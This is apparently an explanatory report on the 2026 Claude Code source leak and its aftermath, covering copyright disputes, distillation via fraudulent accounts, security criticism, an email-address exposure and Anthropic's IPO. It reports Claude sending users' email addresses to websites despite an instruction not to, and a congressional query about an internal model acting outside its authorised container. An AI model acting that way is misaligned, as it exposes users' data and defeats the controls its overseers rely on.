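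Dykema also calls the code unpublished, and courts give unpublished works more protection. Even if the code still counted as unpublished after the accidental release, the type of work is only one factor in fair use. That factor favoured the authors in *Bartz*, but the court still ruled against them on training.

Anthropic's best objection would be that the rival was building a competing product. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a Delaware court ruled that Ross's use of Thomson Reuters's legal material was not transformative, because Ross had used it to train a competing tool for finding court opinions. Alsup thought Claude was different because it writes new text. A system trained on Claude Code mainly to reproduce its functions might look more like Ross's tool. That objection would be much weaker against a general model trained on the code among billions of other works, which is how Anthropic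 describes its own training on lyrics.

Anthropic would need more than competition as grounds for objecting to a rival's coding model. The writers who sued Anthropic complained that Claude would produce a flood of competing books, and Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Anthropic benefited from that reasoning and would have to explain why it didn't also protect the rival.

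### An AI that rewrites the code

In a rewrite such as claw-code, an AI reads the code to write a replacement, and no training is needed. Anthropic could object to the finished program if it copied protected expression, because its defence in *Bartz* never covered that kind of output. It could also consistently blame the person who ordered the rewrite rather than OpenAI, whose Codex did the work, since it says that users who ask Claude for lyrics are responsible for the output.

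A close translation of a program can still infringe copyright. Ball understates the risk of rewriting by suggesting that copyright no longer applies once someone changes the order of a program's operations.

Anthropic would find it harder to attack the temporary copies made during a rewrite. Its lawyers had cited *Sega* to argue that courts should judge such copying by its ultimate purpose. A developer who studied the leaked files only to learn their methods could cite the same case. Alsup read *Sega* more narrowly, noting that the game company had bought its copies and made more solely to find out what compatibility required. Anthropic could now adopt that reading, but it would again be relying on a point on which it had lost.

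### Distillation and the Reddit lawsuit

Critics can find a similar tension in Anthropic's complaints about distillation, which its decoy tools were meant to hinder. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published five weeks before the leak, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Authors might see a parallel with their own complaints against Anthropic, since these companies had trained their models on text from Anthropic without its permission.

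But Anthropic did not accuse these companies of infringing copyright. It called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and objected that they had used fake accounts, violated its terms and evaded its ban on customers in China. It also warned that the resulting models would lack safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons. Copyright would have been little help anyway, because it probably doesn't cover text that Claude writes by itself.

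Anthropic's complaint was mostly about how the companies got the text, which is different from objecting to the training. Alsup drew a similar distinction about the books, deciding that a company may learn from a text but that this doesn't excuse getting it improperly. Anthropic had argued against the second part of that rule when its own pirated copies were at issue.

Anthropic's position on contracts has shifted in a similar way. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had breached Reddit's user agreement by collecting users' posts to train Claude. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) quotes Anthropic's reply that most of Reddit's claims weren't "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright". If federal copyright law displaced the contract claims, Reddit would have had to argue its case under copyright law, where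 Anthropic could argue fair use.

Judge Trina Thompson rejected this argument on 30 March 2026, the day before the leak became public, and sent the case back to state court. The law firm Crowell explains in *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) that the judge found that every claim involved something beyond copying, such as the breach of Reddit's terms or the alleged evasion of its technical safeguards.

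If Anthropic sued a company for distilling Claude in breach of contract, that company could quote Anthropic's filings against Reddit. It could also cite a 2024 ruling that stopped X Corp. from using state-law claims over scraping to create "its own private copyright system" (Skadden, *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case*, 2024). Anthropic could support its case with the decision it lost to Reddit and with the fake accounts, which involve deception as well as a broken contract.

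### Legal and moral inconsistency

Anthropic's takedown notice doesn't legally contradict its defence of AI training, because the law can forbid people to post a whole program and still allow companies to train on it. Anthropic's conduct after the leak also fits that defence fairly well, since it targeted exact copies and apparently left claw-code alone. Its position in the Reddit case and its complaint about the Chinese companies come closest to a legal contradiction, but it made the complaint in a blog post, so no court has had to reconcile the two.

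Moral inconsistency is easier to show. It means expecting others to respect a limit that you ignored when it was inconvenient, and the evidence from 2021 and 2022 supports that charge. Anthropic knowingly took millions of pirated books, many of which it could have bought, and planned to keep them forever. When Claude Code's source code leaked, Anthropic invoked copyright within about a day.

Anthropic had started buying books two years before the leak and agreed to the settlement seven months before it. A company that has stopped pirating books and paid for having done so can reasonably object when others copy its own work. But Anthropic settled only after Alsup had rejected its defence of the pirated library, so the payment is weak evidence that its attitude to copyright had changed.

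## April to December 2026: scrutiny of Anthropic's security practices

Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, yet in one week in March it had to explain both the open website files and the leaked source code. The two mistakes showed that it published things without enough checks, but they are weak evidence about how well it protects Claude's weights. Many people still concluded that its security was poor in general. Investors don't seem to have minded much, since Anthropic's initial public offering in November was the largest on record.

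### Criticism from security experts

On the day of the leak, Ghaffary and Anderson wrote in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* that the leak raised questions about a company that had "built its brand on prioritizing safety". According to VentureBeat, Gartner, a research firm that advises businesses on buying technology, called the March incidents a "systemic signal". Gartner thought Anthropic's operational discipline lagged so far behind its products that companies should rethink how they evaluate suppliers of AI programming tools.

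"Systemic" implies that the cause was how Anthropic worked, not bad luck. The two exposures came to light five days apart, but Anthropic may have made the mistakes further apart, since nobody has reported how long the website files had been open before Fortune asked about them. The leak of February 2025 supports Gartner better. Any company might accidentally publish a source map once, but one that does so again 13 months later probably never built a check that reliably catches the mistake.

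Roy Paz of LayerX made a similar point to Fortune. He compared a large company's release process to "a vault requiring several keys to open", but said that at Anthropic "a single misconfiguration or misclick" seemed to have been enough. Paz also worried that skilled attackers could use knowledge of Anthropic's internal interfaces and processes to look for ways around its safeguards, Nolan reported. Researchers at the security company Adversa AI reported a critical vulnerability in Claude Code on 2 or 3 April, according to pete-builds (2026), who kept a log of the leak's aftermath.

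Shazhaev (2026), in *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week*, added the botched GitHub takedown to the list and blamed all three incidents on Anthropic growing faster than its infrastructure. That is plausible given how fast Anthropic grew, but the takedown was a lawyer's error about forks and had little to do with infrastructure.

Some of the criticism was exaggerated. In *Anthropic's Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026), an article from the security advisory firm IANS, Jeff Brown said that the leaked techniques "took years and billions of dollars to build". But Claude Code was 13 months old, and most of Claude's expense comes from the model, which didn't leak. Aaron Turner, also of IANS, called the leak a "geopolitical accelerant" that would help America's adversaries catch up, but he gave no example of an adversary using the code.

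The firm's practical advice was better. It told customers to ask who approves an AI supplier's releases and what checks would catch a misconfiguration. Those questions would have been useful before the leak too, and a supplier can answer them without revealing any code.

In Anthropic's defence, the faults were ordinary. Apple has made similar mistakes, and npm's defaults make it easy to publish the wrong file. No model weights or customer data got out. These facts should reassure anyone who thought hackers had broken into Anthropic, but they don't address Gartner's complaint that the company had failed at something ordinary.

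Despite the leak, Gartner named Anthropic a Leader on 20 May in its first report on AI coding agents for large companies, along with Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI, according to Virtualization Review's *AI Firms Push Cloud Giants from 'Leaders' Quadrant* (2026). This was consistent with Gartner's assessment in March, which had contrasted weak operations with a strong product.

### The letter from Josh Gottheimer

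On 2 April, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who works on AI and cybersecurity, wrote to Dario Amodei about the leaks. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) published parts of the letter. Gottheimer called Claude a critical part of American national security operations and warned, "If it is replicated, we sacrifice the competitive edge".

This confuses Claude with Claude Code, whose files contain no weights. Gottheimer's concern about distillation was better founded, because distillation does copy some of a model's abilities. He asked Anthropic to do everything it could to stop companies like DeepSeek from distilling Claude. The leak was somewhat relevant because it revealed the decoy tools Anthropic used against distillation, which a company can filter out once it knows about them. He also asked why Anthropic had weakened some of its internal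 safety rules, and feared that hackers would use the upcoming Mythos model for more attacks.

In the letter, Gottheimer sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and criticised the Trump administration for blocking Claude from government contracts. He argued that Anthropic needed better security because the government should be using Claude.

Anthropic is not known to have answered the letter publicly. Gottheimer's office later published *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, but it concerns a separate issue with Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for securing critical infrastructure. Gottheimer had objected that the programme's confidentiality terms stopped participants from warning others about vulnerabilities.

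### What a packaging error implies about the weights

Anthropic failed to keep a debugging file out of a public package, so it is reasonable to ask whether it can protect its models from theft. Someone who stole a model's weights could run Claude without any of Anthropic's restrictions, and the company couldn't recover the weights.

The mistake could hardly have released the model weights, because they aren't used to build Claude Code. Someone would first have had to copy them into the package's folder, which would have made the package extremely large.

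When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, mainly from sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, a safeguard similar to the vault with several keys that Paz found missing from the release of Claude Code. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

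The speed limit works because model weights are so large. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes per second (both numbers are invented). A thief would need about 28 hours to copy the model, which gives Anthropic time to notice. Copying the 59.8-megabyte source map would take only six seconds. Such a limit doesn't protect source code, so the leak is not evidence that it failed.

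The website files are more worrying for the security of model weights than the source map, even though they contained less. Weights are also files in storage, and access to them also depends on someone choosing the right settings. But the website system made files public by default, which makes sense for a company blog and would be reckless for weights.

The March incidents should lower confidence in the security of Anthropic's model weights only a little. They suggest that Anthropic sometimes relied on people remembering things, and it would be surprising if only one department did so. The evidence that the weights are secure is mainly Anthropic's own description of its controls. Published results of an outside attempt to steal the weights would be much better evidence than either.

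A different set of incidents bears more directly on Anthropic's internal security. In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked the company about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models that had become public in July. Anthropic answered on 24 August, but in a letter of 2 September, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the answer "insufficient" because Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. One of these was how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment it is supposed to stay in. A model that leaves its container has defeated a security control, which did not happen in the source code leak because no control blocked the source map's release.

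### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic promised preventive measures on the day of the leak, and Boris Cherny soon reported better automation. Cherny also wrote that the process had a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly", as quoted by Live in the Future. He didn't say how many of those steps Anthropic automated.

Anthropic has not published a list of the new checks. Outsiders who wrote that it needed to repair its `.npmignore` file were guessing at both the cause and the fix. One obvious measure would be to extend the automatic search for codenames, which already stopped faulty builds, so that it also stopped any package containing a `.map` file. This would take a few lines of code. Anthropic has probably done something similar, but there is no public confirmation.

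Anthropic's own installer was already in wide use in 2025, so the leak can't have been the reason for the move from npm. Anthropic also continued to use npm after the leak, and in early November 2026 npm still listed current versions of Claude Code. The installer isn't a complete safeguard against similar leaks, because Bun can embed a source map in an executable file too.

By 2 November Claude Code had reached version 2.1.317, and no further leak of its source is known. That is only slightly encouraging, because Anthropic had also gone 13 months without a known source map leak, from February 2025 until the leak in March 2026.

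### The email addresses

On 5 November the GitHub user taylor-edwards reported that Claude Code had been sending users' email addresses to websites. *Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the fault and that a Hacker News discussion of it got almost 1,000 points.

The address was in the User-Agent, a line of text with which a program identifies itself when it requests a web page. An invented example:

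```
User-Agent: page-reader/1.0 (ana@example.com)
```

Lydia Hallie, who works on the Claude Code team, explained that Anthropic had added the account's email address to the context the model receives because users had complained about Claude inventing names in the `@author` line of code comments. Some websites ask automated programs for a contact address. OpenNET's *Claude Code раскрывал email пользователя при обращении к некоторым сайтам* (2026) names Wikipedia and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as examples. When Claude wrote its own command to fetch a page from such a site, it sometimes gave the user's address, though nobody at Anthropic had programmed it to do so. The harness's built-in web tools weren't affected because they use a fixed User-Agent.

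Sending the address was in line with the technical standard for web requests, which recommends that automated programs give a contact address, but the user had not agreed to it. Since August, the context had also included an instruction to use the address only for identification and not to send it to outside services unless asked. Claude sometimes sent it anyway, just as it can ignore a rule in `CLAUDE.md`.

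The sequence of events was as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | First reports about how Claude Code uses the address |
| August | Version 2.1.234 includes the instruction not to send it unasked |
| 2 November | Version 2.1.317 adds a check that asks the user before a command sends the address |
| 5 November | taylor-edwards posts the report on GitHub |
| 6 November | The slower "stable" channel is still on version 2.1.311, without the check |
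| 9 November | New tests raise doubts about the check |

*Anthropic reconnaît avoir fait fuiter les adresses e-mail de ses utilisateurs* (Lazzaroni, 2026) is the source for the April date and the doubts about the check. Hallie had already admitted that the check had a gap. It could stop a command that contained the address, but if Claude wrote the address into a script and then ran the script, the command might be only `python fetch.py`. The better fix was to remove the address from the context so that Claude couldn't send it, which Anthropic planned to do in a release the following week.

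It is unclear how early Anthropic knew about the problem. The team said it had learned of it from complaints on Reddit a few days before the GitHub report. *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs* (Claessens, 2026) says that people had been warning the company for months about its use of the addresses. Those early warnings may have concerned only the presence of the address in the context. But the August instruction shows that someone at Anthropic had at least thought of the danger by then, and had chosen a fix that depended on the model following the instruction.

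taylor-edwards also blamed Claude Code for dozens of scam emails a day. That could be true, but it is hard to prove. Wikipedia and the SEC are unlikely to have passed the address to criminals, so it would have to have come from some other site that Claude visited, or from a source that had nothing to do with Claude.

Anthropic apologised. The fault was unrelated to the source leak and, unlike the hidden markers that users had found in June, was not deliberate. But Anthropic could no longer say, as it could in March, that its mistakes had exposed only its own secrets, because by November they had also exposed its customers' email addresses.

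### The share prospectus and the listing

On 27 March, before the source code leaked, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported that Anthropic was in early talks with banks about an initial public offering (IPO). Several writers therefore expected the leak to cause trouble with investors. CPO Magazine wrote that the company had "likely suffered serious damage" at "a uniquely bad time". DigitalToday relayed a more cautious forecast that repeated incidents could stand out as a risk factor during the listing.

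In late May, two months after the leak, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In February its valuation had been $380 billion.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus became public on 26 October. American companies have to warn investors about anything that could seriously hurt the business. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the whole document is 335 pages long. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's statement that Claude writes "a large and growing share of our code" and its warning that misaligned behaviour by the models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". Anthropic had blamed the March leak on a person, so this is a different danger, but the two could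 combine if people check Claude's work as loosely as they checked version 2.1.88.

If the prospectus mentions the leak at all, the mention was not prominent enough to get much attention. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the document closely, and none of the ten main takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concerns the leak. They cover matters such as who controls the company, how much computing power it has promised to buy and how fast it is growing. A brief mention in 93 pages of risks would be easy to miss, and would not mean that Anthropic considered the leak important.

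On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 per share for 825 million shares. Two days later the company went public with 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press. The price rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. Demand for the shares was strong even if the leak deterred some investors.

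The forecast of serious damage to the offering was therefore wrong, as far as anyone can tell. But the successful listing doesn't show that the leak was harmless, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth without it. If the leak cost the company $2 billion in lost advantage over its rivals, that would be a large loss but only about 0.1 percent of $1.75 trillion, far too little to detect in the price.

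Investors also had much bigger numbers to consider. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. Mowshowitz put revenue growth at about 45 percent in three months, which counted as a disappointment. He attributed Anthropic's difficulties that quarter mostly to customers' dissatisfaction with its models and strong competition from OpenAI. Copying of the leaked harness could have contributed a little to that competition, but there is no evidence that it did.

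A share price also reflects only what investors expect to earn. Anthropic's value would not reflect the harm to people who installed malware while looking for the leaked code, or to developers whose forks GitHub disabled.
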